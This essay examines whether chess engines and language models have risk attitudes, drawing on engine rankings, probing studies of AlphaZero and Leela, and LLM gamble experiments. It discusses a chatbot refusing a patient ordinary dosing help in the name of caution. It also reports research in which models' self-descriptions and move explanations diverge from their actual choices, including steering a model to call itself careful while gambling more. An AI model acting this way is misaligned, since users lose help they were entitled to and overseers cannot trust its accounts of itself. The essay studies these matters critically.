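Computer-chess enthusiasts already rank engines by style. In *The Engine Aggressiveness Score Ratinglist*, Pohl calculates each engine's score from a collection of 120,000 games. An engine scores higher for sacrifices and short wins, and lower for "bad draws", which end with many pieces still on the board. In a statement that Pohl reprints, Adam Kulju relied on the score when he called his engine Patricia the most aggressive superhuman engine ever created.

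The bad-draw part of the score is closest to variance, and it separates engines clearly. In *Question for Stefan about his EAS tool*, Pohl (2024) gave bad-draw rates of 5 per cent or less for Patricia and up to 26 per cent for less aggressive engines. Another participant warned that penalising short draws might discourage sacrifices, because an engine that has sacrificed material sometimes needs perpetual check to avoid losing. A third compared the whole score to making racehorses run on two legs because humans do, and Pohl saw nothing wrong with that.

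The sacrifice part has a more serious problem. In *FCP Tourney-Ki, final results*, Pohl explained that an early version counted sacrifices only in games the engine had won. Suppose two engines each sacrifice in 20 games out of 100. The stronger one wins 15 of those games and 35 others, so 30 per cent of its wins contain a sacrifice. The weaker one wins 2 of its sacrifice games and 18 others, so its figure is 10 per cent. Both sacrificed equally often, but the stronger engine looks three times as aggressive. Pohl noted that a weak engine with few wins can also get a misleadingly high score.

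In *Experimental testrun of Revenge 1.0, testing my EAS-tool*, Pohl (2024) called Revenge 1.0 the strongest really aggressive engine apart from Stockfish and Torch, another top engine. Revenge played 15,000 games against 15 much stronger engines, winning 465 and scoring 18.3 per cent, which means it drew about 4,560 and lost nearly 10,000. Pohl later reported that 31.18 per cent of its wins contained a sacrifice. That is 145 games, or about one in a hundred of those it played, and the figure leaves out any sacrifices that failed.

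The variance formula from the previous section gives about 0.073 for Revenge's results. With its average score, the variance could have been anywhere between 0.058 and 0.150, depending on the number of draws, so an engine famous for its aggression had results near the low end of the possible range. Revenge was so outclassed that it mostly lost or drew whatever its style, so the low variance doesn't show that it played cautiously.

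Comparing a player with their own past avoids some of these difficulties. In *Risk Preferences*, Cameron, Maitra and colleagues did this for people, using about ten million games spanning more than 50 years, and found that risk-taking falls fastest before the age of about 30. Pohl found a similar change between versions of Revenge. Only 13.18 per cent of version 3.0's wins contained a sacrifice, less than half the figure for version 1.0. The two versions weren't matched for strength, so we can't tell whether the newer one became less willing to sacrifice or just won more games in other ways.

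The rankings also depend on the formula. In *EAS-Tool V6.0 released*, Pohl (2025) added a bonus for early sacrifices and overhauled the scoring. Rebel Extreme 1.1 replaced Patricia 3.1 at the top of the new list, which he posted in *EAS-Tool V6.0*.

### Why strength gets in the way

Stockfish 16 ranked just above Revenge 1.0 on Pohl's list, so the score may partly measure strength. In the forum thread *Aggression Test*, chesskobra asked for evidence that an engine is as aggressive against stronger opponents as against weaker ones.

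A strong player can safely enter positions that would be dangerous for a weaker one. Suppose a sacrifice works only if the attacker finds the one correct move ten times in a row. A player who finds each move 99 per cent of the time will succeed in about 90 per cent of games, while one who finds each move 90 per cent of the time will succeed in only about 35 per cent. The weaker player is taking a far bigger gamble, but any measure based on the position alone gives both players the same score.

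Measuring the spread of results doesn't remove the problem. An engine that scores 90 per cent can't have a variance above 0.09, while one that scores 50 per cent can reach 0.25. If a strong engine beats weak opponents with wild attacks, its results will hardly vary. Against its equals, the same attacks might produce very few draws, and so a wide spread of results.

### A fair test

Suppose someone claims that engine A plays riskily and engine B doesn't, meaning that A chooses moves with more variable results when the average result is the same. To test this, we would first have to make the engines equally strong, for example by giving the better one less time. Less time may change an engine's style, so we should repeat the test with more time for both engines.

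Both engines should then play the same openings with both colours. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) shows how to control the openings. It forced Stockfish to play ten different first moves for White, and ten replies to 1.e4 for Black, at each of three strength settings. Stockfish played 290 games for each combination of opening and setting. If results vary as much as in Chassy and Gobet's human games, an average from 290 games is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. Reliably detecting the difference in draws between the open and closed games in Chassy and Gobet's data would take about 2,700 games of each kind.

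The experiment also included Connect Four, where the first move matters a lot, to check that the method could detect a large effect. Leela could provide a similar check here, since it should score as riskier with a draw value of 0.4 than the same network with a draw value of 0.5. If the test doesn't detect that difference, finding no difference between A and B is weak evidence that none exists.

The opponents should range from weaker to stronger and include more than one kind of player. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network that chess masters found aggressive and enterprising. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people online but an estimated 2299 against engines, which were better at refuting its sacrifices. The two ratings come from different pools of players, so they can be compared only roughly. Still, whether two programs are equally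 strong depends on the opponent, so A and B should score about the same against each one.

Finally, the claim should predict moves that nobody has seen yet. Park did something similar when he fixed his positions and methods before looking at games from June 2026, eight months after his first sample. The gaps he had found in the first sample largely reappeared, even among players who had not been in it.

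For A and B, we could choose 200 new positions in which an independent engine gives two moves the same average result but very different chances of a draw. Suitable positions should not be hard to find. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) looked at 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship and found that about 64 per cent of positions were within a pawn of equality.

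We would predict that A usually chooses the sharper move, the one with fewer draws. If A had no preference, it would do so about 100 times, and it would reach 120 by chance in fewer than one in 300 repeats of the test. But both engines might favour the sharper moves for some ordinary chess reason that the independent engine missed, so A should also choose them more often than B and other engines of the same strength do. The sharper moves should also be of different kinds, as Bennett's condition requires. If they were all sacrifices, "it likes to sacrifice" might describe A's choices just as well.

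No published comparison of engines seems to meet all these conditions. Pohl's list has many games and a range of engine opponents, but it doesn't match engines for strength. Cerioli and colleagues tried to match strength, but only between people and a heavily weakened Stockfish, and they didn't test whether any engine chooses the more variable option when the averages are equal.

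## From 2021: looking for human chess concepts inside neural networks

The test in the previous section could show that an engine prefers quiet moves, but not why. For Shannon's or Turing's program, we can find the cause by reading the rules. AlphaZero's and Leela's networks consist of millions of unlabeled learned numbers, so even their programmers can't tell which, if any, concern danger. Since 2021, researchers have used probes to look for such numbers.

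When a network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate model that tries to work out a known fact about the position from one layer's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted king safety = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the probe's weights using many positions that another program has already scored for king safety, then test the probe on new positions. The probe has to be simple because a powerful enough one could calculate king safety itself from where the pieces stand, and researchers would learn nothing about the network from its success.

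### What the probes found in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021; journal version 2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues applied this method to a network trained without human games. They took concepts such as king safety, threats and mobility from Stockfish 8's evaluation and wrote 116 more. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they trained a separate probe for each concept, at each layer and at many points in the network's million training steps. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw board and probes to predict random numbers.

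They scored the probes for numerical concepts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The probe for Stockfish's total evaluation scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once training had reached 64,000 steps. Probes for many concepts became more accurate at around 32,000 steps. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately in later layers, so the network was computing at least one of its opponent's possible moves.

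Probes for several pawn concepts, however, did poorly, and a few failed completely. The score for threats in general was fairly low, and in the trained network it peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The network may have used that information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't detect. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

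McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from six of Stockfish's scores. Material began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility after about 32,000. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before seeing these results. He thought the main difference between the versions at 32,000 and 64,000 steps was their understanding of king safety. The earlier version overestimated its own attacks and underestimated its opponent's. It was misjudging the attacks rather than accepting a known danger, though a spectator could have called it reckless.

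The study also bears on Kasparov's claim that AlphaZero's style reflects the truth about chess. When McGrath and colleagues trained the network again, it developed concepts in much the same way but did not always favor the same openings. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, two of four training runs ended with a strong preference for 3...Nf6 and the other two preferred 3...a6. Both moves are good, so chance in training seems to have determined at least this part of its style.

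### Information that a network has but doesn't use

A probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe detects. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between what probes could detect and what the network used in Maia-2, which predicts the move a human of a given rating would play. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at its lowest rating setting and the best move at higher ones. Then they trained probes for 172 concepts, including threats to pieces and the safety of the king and queen. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time at every rating setting.

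Yet at settings too low for Maia-2 to find the best move, its predicted move failed to deal with the relevant concept 93.7 per cent of the time. For example, it might neither move nor defend an attacked piece. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the activations into moves. For ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. Since the rest of the network was unchanged, the information needed for the better moves must already have been in the activations.

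*Maia-2* (2024), the paper that introduced the network, had reported that probes read some concepts less well after the point where the rating enters the calculation, so the two studies don't agree entirely. But if the later study is right, we can't infer from a careless move that a network failed to register the danger, or from a successful probe for danger that the network will avoid it.

To find out what information a network uses, researchers change its activations and see whether its move changes. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using Leela's network running without search. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They ran each puzzle twice, once unchanged and once with a small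 change such as an extra piece, and copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first.

Copying them for the square where Leela's following move would land had a surprisingly large effect. In one of the later layers, it cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent on average. Copying them for the most sensitive unrelated square would have cut it only to about 37 per cent. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its type, cut the probability from 50 to 18 per cent or lower. That number controlled how much information passed from the square of the later move to the square of the first. A probe could also identify Leela's best following move with 92 per cent accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found signs of look-ahead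 up to seven moves deep, and of several lines being considered at once.

Many of these puzzles begin with a sacrifice. If the network already represents the follow-up when it gives up the piece, the move is closer to Spielmann's sham sacrifice than to a gamble. This applies only to puzzles with one clearly winning line, so it doesn't cover AlphaZero's bishop sacrifice on move 30, whose benefit came 22 moves later.

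### Concepts without a human name

Probes can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started from AlphaZero's own choices instead. They compared the line of play its search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a pattern in the activations that distinguished the preferred line. They kept a pattern only if examples of it could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to choose better moves. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the patterns. A pattern also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

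The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, describes how four leading grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. They attempted puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Each had only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, and their combined total rose from about 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. No grandmaster practised on unrelated positions for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from practice or easier puzzles.

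Schut and colleagues also tested whether AlphaZero used such concepts. When they strengthened the activation pattern for a known strategic theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme.

One of the new concepts, gaining space while behind in material, is negatively related to Stockfish's score for king safety. In one example AlphaZero is a pawn down and advances the pawns in front of its king. The grandmaster who studied the position saw "zero counterplay" for Black, so the advance was less daring than it looks. An exposed king is dangerous only if the opponent can attack it, so a low score for king safety need not mean that results will vary widely.

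### The nearest thing to caution

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, came closest to finding caution inside a network. They worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at some earlier layer, but its final output was a different move. Of these puzzles, 87.3 per cent involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network's final choice was a quiet move.

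According to Stockfish's scores, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats, while the late layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activations in a late layer to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The network now solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before. Shifting the activations in random directions helped far less.

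Sandmann and colleagues concluded that "safety priors", habits of safe play learned in training, had overridden the solution. The experiment shows that a fairly simple change to the network's activations makes it bolder. But they found the direction of that change by calculating which shift in the activations would most affect the safety of the chosen moves. Such a direction will alter the network's behaviour whether or not the activations along it represent danger. They also say that the network's own representation of safety is unknown, and that Stockfish's scores are only a substitute.

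The habit is also hard to describe as a dislike of variance. In 45.6 per cent of the puzzles the winning line ends in checkmate, so a player who saw that line and disliked variance would choose the sacrifice, which has hardly any. The quiet move was also worse on average. When Sandmann and colleagues applied the network's own value output to the positions after both moves, it rated the winning move higher in 97.0 per cent of cases. With enough search, the complete engine played the winning move. So the network erred towards safety in these puzzles, but that doesn't make Leela a cautious engine.

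Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a similar mistake in another Leela network. They broke its activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to something specific, such as the squares that a rook defends. In one position, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, and gave a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. When the researchers switched off the feature that registers White's own pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6 per cent.

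They attributed the mistake to an overestimate of defensive needs, which had pushed the network towards a "more conservative continuation". That is plausible for this one position, but the feature they switched off responds to the player's own pawns in general. The experiment shows that the pawn on g2 caused the network's mistake, but not whether anything in the network represented safety.

### An experiment that could decide it

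Researchers have looked for several concepts related to danger, including king safety and threats of checkmate, but no published study seems to have probed a chess network for sharpness or variance. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reviews earlier work on concepts such as the bishop pair, the layout of the board, look-ahead and "aimless" knight moves, but does not mention sharpness or variance.

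The best network to search for a concept of risk would be one with a single value output, like AlphaZero's. Leela's newer networks output the chance of a draw, so their last layers must contain what is needed to calculate variance, and finding it there would be unsurprising. AlphaZero's games do differ in variance. When McGrath and colleagues had the versions from 64,000 and 128,000 training steps play each other, 33.8 per cent of games from tactical openings were drawn, compared with 58.4 per cent from quiet ones.

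The researchers would first need positions with the same average result but different spreads. Suppose they play each position out several hundred times, and one gives win/draw/loss percentages of 5/90/5 while another gives 40/20/40. Both average 0.5, but their variances are 0.025 and 0.20, so a probe that separates them can't be relying on the average. The two groups should also have similar numbers of pieces and similarly exposed kings. Otherwise, the probe might only be detecting the number of pieces, since positions with few pieces are often drawn.

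Some of the positions used to test a probe should also be unfamiliar, because a probe that works only in ordinary positions might be reading memorised patterns. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examines a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares.

If the probe succeeded, the researchers would remove the part of the activations that it reads and see whether the engine still tended to choose the quieter of two equally good moves. They would have to check that the engine still rated the two moves equally, because an AlphaZero-like network may use sharpness to work out the average result. If so, the removal would change which move it rates higher. They would also remove a random part of the same size to measure how much any disturbance of the network affects its choices.

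| Does the engine prefer quieter moves? | Can a probe read variance? | Does removing it end the preference? | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Not relevant | The engine isn't cautious, even if it represents variance |
| Yes | No | Can't be tested | It has a cautious disposition, but the cause is unknown |
| Yes | Yes | No | It has a cautious disposition and information about variance, but the one doesn't seem to depend on the other |
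| Yes | Yes | Yes | It plays cautiously because of a state that represents variance |

If having a concept means having a representation that guides its choices, the last result would show that such an engine has a concept of risk. The engine might still merely execute the rule that makes it avoid variance, as Cummins's programs did.

A similar experiment could test for uncertainty. Three of Park's sharpness measures record how much Stockfish's evaluation changes as it searches from depth 12 to depth 28. The researchers could measure how much Leela's own evaluation changes between a short search and a long one, and train a probe to predict this change from the network's activations before any search. If the probe worked, and removing the information it used made Leela more likely to play moves it had probably misjudged, then Leela's original choices would have taken its possible mistakes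 into account.

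## From 2023: human character words applied to language models

A language model is a program trained to continue text. Unlike Leela, it can respond in fluent sentences when asked whether it plays cautiously. Those sentences can explain what risk is, give reasons for a chess move and describe the model as careful.

This doesn't show that "careful" fits what the model does. We could make Shannon's 1950 program print "I prefer to play it safe" after every move, and its moves would stay the same. A language model's sentences are much less arbitrary, but it learned them from human writing, in which people often call themselves careful, and from further training based on which answers people like. Both could teach a model to describe itself as careful without changing how it chooses between safe and risky options.

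People can also be wrong about their own behavior, as the timid club player was when she sincerely denied avoiding risks. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the economists' distinction between stated preferences (what someone says they prefer) and revealed preferences (what they choose) to language models. Researchers have to measure a model's choices separately from its statements to find out whether the two agree.

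### Choices between gambles

In the prompts used in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), a model starts with $100 and has to name the price it would pay for a gamble with stated chances of winning $100, $50 or nothing. The prizes are evenly spaced, like the points for a win, a draw and a loss in chess. A risk-averse model would pay less than $50 for an even chance of $100 or nothing, and a risk-seeking one would pay more.

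In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), two OpenAI models answered lottery questions in place of survey respondents from four datasets. Both models were generally more risk averse than the real respondents. But their answers differed significantly between English and Chinese versions of the questions, which is odd if the caution is a steady trait. The models were also standing in for other people, so their answers may reflect predictions about the respondents rather than any attitude of their own.

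Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested how much such details matter. They gave 20 models three pairs of gambles, varying the order of the two options, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. They either stated the chances or only listed past payoffs. They also gave the gambles to 360 people.

The models fell into two groups. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly took the gamble with the higher average payoff. Their choices had a correlation of between 0.86 and 1 with those of an imaginary player who always does so, and the order of the options made almost no difference. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, had correlations below 0.5 with that player, and their choices often changed with the order or the wording. (The figure for people was only 0.14, probably because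 the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the average.)

On these gambles, the reasoning models were close to risk-neutral, like AlphaZero's evaluation. The conversational models were not, but it's hard to call them cautious because they took the safe option only when it came first. Three pairs of gambles are a small sample, though, and few decisions outside a laboratory come with stated probabilities.

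In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) used richer tasks and found more stability. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone in an unpredictable wind, decided how urgently patients needed treatment, and divided money between safer and riskier investments. In each task, they rated the danger from 0 to 100. Sun and colleagues then compared how boldly different models acted when they gave the same danger rating.

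Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Sun and colleagues left it out of their main statistic after seeing the results, but the agreement among the other five is still unlikely to be luck. If the orders were random, five given models would match across all three tasks about once in 14,400 attempts. If any one of the six could be dropped, a match would occur at most once in 2,400 attempts.

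So these models are consistent in some way, though it may not be in their attitude to risk. Suppose two models fly the drone the same way, but one rates the danger at 40 and the other at 60. This method would score the second as bolder, because it flew the same way despite rating the danger higher. A model that usually gives high ratings would therefore look bold in all three tasks. The tasks also don't isolate variance. In the medical one, underestimating a patient's condition was penalised more heavily than overestimating it, so even a model that only maximised its average score would often play safe.

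Sun and colleagues also found that the models covered a much narrower range of attitudes than the people. They suggested that training had removed the extremes. That may be true, but a sample of six will usually cover a narrower range than a sample of a hundred.

### What a model says and what it chooses

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared models' self-descriptions with their choices. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations, much as Sandmann and colleagues had done with Leela, and measured the effect on its answers to personality questionnaires and its play in two standard risk games. In one game the player turns over cards for points until they stop or hit a losing card, and in the other they pump up a balloon that may burst.

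They obtained the patterns in different ways. Some came from descriptions of a risk-taking or outgoing person, some from the model's own bolder and more careful choices in a game, and some from instructions such as to flip as many cards as possible. They tried each kind on four small open models and counted the combinations of method, model and test in which it had a clear effect:

| Source of the pattern | Effect on choices | Effect on self-description |
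|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a person | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions for the game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

A pattern that made a model call itself a risk-taker did not make it take risks. The instructions seemed to affect both the model's self-description and its choices, but "flip as many cards as possible" may just push a model towards larger numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed such cues, only 32 per cent of the effect on choices remained. They also combined two patterns to move the model's self-description and its choices in opposite directions, which worked in 69 to 89 per cent of attempts, so someone could apparently build a model that calls itself careful while gambling more.

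The experiment shows that a model's words can fail to match its choices when researchers intervene. It doesn't show that this usually happens without intervention, and larger models may differ from these four, which had only about 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

The patterns taken from a model's own choices kept only 7 per cent of their effect when applied to the other game. A pattern that makes a model turn over more cards hardly makes it pump the balloon further, so it seems to be about cards more than about risk. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a belief, including that it guides behaviour and that it occurs across different domains. If a representation of risk must meet the same conditions, the descriptions of a person fail the one about behaviour and the choice patterns fail the one about domains.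 The card pattern would also fail Bennett's condition, since "turns over many cards" already covers everything it does.

### Language models at the chessboard

Until recently, most language models played chess too badly for anyone to discuss their style. The best model in *LLM CHESS* (2025) reached a rating of 758, about the level of an average online player. Some models lost only because they kept making invalid moves or ran out of conversation turns.

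By October 2026 language models were playing much better chess. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 and Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201 on the rating scale of the website Lichess, from 32 games each. This scale differs from the one in *LLM CHESS*, so the ratings can't be compared directly. Their own model, QUEEN, connects one of Leela's networks to a small language model. It reached 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster playing blitz on Lichess.

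*Who is a Better Player* (2025) reports that Grok-3 "adopted a more aggressive posture" than its opponent early in a game. This may well describe the moves, but one game can't show a disposition. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) went further when discussing Google's Gemini 3 models, which led a public chess leaderboard at the time, and wrote that their written "thoughts" reveal reasoning based on concepts such as king safety.

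The thoughts mention king safety, but showing that it influenced the choice of move would take a further test, and such tests are rare. Of the 84 lines of research that *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* mapped, 63 dealt with the choice of a move, 17 with planning and only five with whether an explanation matches the reasoning behind the move.

Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, ran one such test on 200 endgame puzzles. She had models explain their moves, deleted every direct mention of the move, and asked a model to work out the move from the position and the remaining explanation. GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own moves about 39 per cent of the time, but it may simply have chosen the same moves again on seeing the same positions. Two other models recovered only 6 to 10 per cent.

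In a smaller comparison, one of those two models, Llama-3.3-70B, found the move 4.7 per cent of the time from the position alone, 7.3 per cent with the edited explanation and 68 per cent with the unedited one. Nearly all the useful information was in the name of the move. But the models in this study were weak at chess and are now old, and a stronger player might have got more out of the edited explanations.

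Bhaskar and colleagues compared moves with stated plans more directly, by asking each model for its move and the line of play it expected to follow. In 1,000 tactical puzzles, GPT-5.6-Sol's first move was free of serious error 81.9 per cent of the time, but its whole line only 65.1 per cent of the time. So in about one puzzle in six, it chose an acceptable move and supported it with a faulty plan. Human players, too, may choose a move because it looks right and then calculate badly.

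QUEEN played far better than GPT-5.6-Sol but explained its moves less well. On a five-point scale for using chess concepts accurately, it scored 2.76, against 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 3.30 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. GPT-5.6-Sol was also the judge, which may have raised its score.

A language model's written plan can badly misdescribe the board even in noughts and crosses, a much simpler game than chess. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model trained on the game. In one position, the model wrote that its move would force a win because the opponent would have to reply in the centre. The centre was already occupied, and the model was about to lose. The paper counts the move as optimal, which is true only because both of the remaining moves lost. In another position, the model wrote that only one square was empty when six were, and again played an optimal move. Any of the four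 corners would have been optimal there, so a random move would have succeeded two times in three. These examples are good evidence that the written plans were wrong, but they give little reason to think the model had some better, hidden method.

None of these studies checked whether a model that states a plan in a full game still follows it ten moves later. To test for caution, we could ask a model before each game whether it intends to play safely, then check whether its answer predicts which of two equally good moves it chooses.

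### The argument over human terms

Researchers and philosophers disagree about how to describe language models. Before chatbots were common, Shevlin and Halina's *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care* (2019) welcomed exchanges between psychology and AI research but warned that both fields need to use words such as "theory of mind" carefully and consistently. If psychologists use a term for a whole family of abilities and programmers use it for a score on one test, they will understand the same sentence differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even experts can beg the question by using words that imply understanding, and it recommends describing specific capacities. On this view, we should say that a model took the certain $50 in eight trials out of ten rather than call it "cautious".

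That is a good rule for reporting an experiment. But the narrow description predicts only how the model will respond to another offer of $50, while "cautious" also predicts how it will make decisions about a drone or a patient. If the broader predictions come true, the narrow description has left something out. Sun and colleagues made a first attempt to show that they come true.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. In one of their examples, a chatbot says it has thought of an object, and the user tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object. If the user regenerates that answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one. A chatbot's chess plan could be similar, changing each time we ask but always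 fitting the moves so far. Its statement "I never gamble" could likewise be a line that suits the character it is playing.

The idea explains why self-descriptions change so easily, but a role could still be a disposition. If a model plays a careful character in every conversation, and the character's caution governs its choices as well as its words, then users can rely on that caution much as they would rely on a person's. Whether the caution governs the choices has to be tested, and in Kocielnik and colleagues' small models it mostly didn't govern them.

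Other philosophers are willing to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models if that best explains what the models do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define this view, called interpretationism, as holding that a system has such attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied it to ChatGPT in 2025. Interpretationism is closely related to Dennett's intentional stance, and its main attraction is that we judge machines by the standard we already use for one another. We can apply it without settling whether a model is conscious, and even very simple creatures could count as having beliefs and desires.

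Language models create a difficulty for interpretationism that chess engines didn't, because they describe themselves as well as make choices. If a model says it hates risk but pumps the balloon until it bursts, one interpreter could say that it likes risk and is wrong about itself, and another that it dislikes risk and plays badly. An interpretationist can reply that the better interpretation is the one that predicts more new behaviour, but which one does may depend on whether we mostly want to predict conversations or decisions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act, which gives them more evidence to decide such cases.

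Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. If so, a model that prints "I am cautious" has said nothing true or false about itself. Like Searle's argument about Deep Blue, this doesn't address whether the model's choices are cautious.

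The remaining objection is that people who read that a model is cautious may trust it with their savings, even if the writer meant only that it did well on a card game. Such language has already spread with AlphaZero. A Mind Matters article (2020) quotes an essay in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz told readers that AlphaZero "played gambits and took risks", although its evaluation gave no weight to variance. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) also gives some evidence that the way models are presented affects which mental capacities people attribute to them.

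The effect of wording alone may be small. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 people passages about AI with or without human-like language and found no substantial difference in their views afterwards. A passage about the dangers of AI did change people's views, so the experiment could detect an effect. But each person read only a short text, and Hou and colleagues accept that years of exposure could have more influence. Misjudging one model's caution could also have serious consequences for someone whose general opinion of AI never changes.

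### Mistakes carried over from chess

People who looked for a deep reason behind Deep Blue's random rook move mistook a bug for a plan. This mistake is even easier to make with language models, because the model will supply the plan. Badanin (2026) found in *CHSM8* that 6 to 11 per cent of QUEEN's answers in test games contained no move or an illegal one. If someone asked the model why it had moved a bishop through a pawn, it might well produce a reason. Deep Blue's logs recorded the calculation that led to its move. A language model's explanation can look like such a log, but it is more text from the same process that produced the move, and it may be wrong in the same way.

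It would be a similar mistake to explain Grok 4's results by inventing a personality that is daring with machines and gentle with patients. Grok 4 gave quite different danger ratings when it faced the same drone conditions again, and made different decisions at similar ratings, so some of its apparent daring may be inconsistency.

People can also mistake a setting for a temperament, as they did with contempt in Leela. Badanin trained CHSM8, a chess model that takes a written description of a playing style. When told to trade queens as early as possible, it had done so by move 20 in 66 per cent of games, compared with 23 per cent without instructions. When told to attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material, it gave check only slightly more often, on 7.5 per cent of its moves instead of 6.8. Its rating fell by 150 points, and its average error per move grew from 2.17 pawns to 2.80.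 Badanin warns that the drop in rating doesn't show whether the model was attacking as instructed or just playing badly. A spectator who didn't know about the instruction might call the model reckless by nature. Users can easily make the same mistake with chatbots, because companies often give them written instructions that users never see.

A model that calculates well can look brave in gambles, as in chess. Suppose two models must each choose between a certain $60 and a 70 per cent chance of $100. A model that works out that the gamble is worth $70 on average will take it, while one that can't do the sum may settle for the $60. The first looks braver, but it would turn down the same gamble for a certain $80. Ge and colleagues found that open models trained in mathematical reasoning came much closer to always choosing the higher average than the ordinary versions of those models did. A fair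 test of a model's attitude to risk therefore has to check that the model can tell when two averages are equal.

Calling Stockfish cautious has no effect on its next move, but telling a language model that it is cautious might change how it plays. Asking a model about its character may therefore change the behaviour that its answer is supposed to describe. Kocielnik and colleagues kept their questionnaires and games in separate sessions for this reason, since a model that has just called itself careful may go on to act carefully. Even irrelevant text can have an effect. When Parfenova gave a model an explanation that belonged to a different puzzle, the model often became less likely to rank the correct move among its top three.

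It is also less clear what counts as a choice for a language model than for a chess engine. An engine that plays a losing move loses the game, and its designers built or trained it to avoid that. A language model that picks the riskier of two imaginary gambles doesn't win or lose anything. Its answer, the letter A or B, is text just like "I am cautious". Its choices become easier to tell apart from its words when it acts through other software, for example by moving real money.

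Chess also has an agreed scale of results, with a draw between a loss and a win. Outside games, people may disagree about which option is safe. If a chatbot refuses to tell a patient what dose of a medicine to take, the company may regard that as caution, since nobody can blame it for a wrong answer. But if the patient then guesses the dose, the refusal may have been riskier for them.
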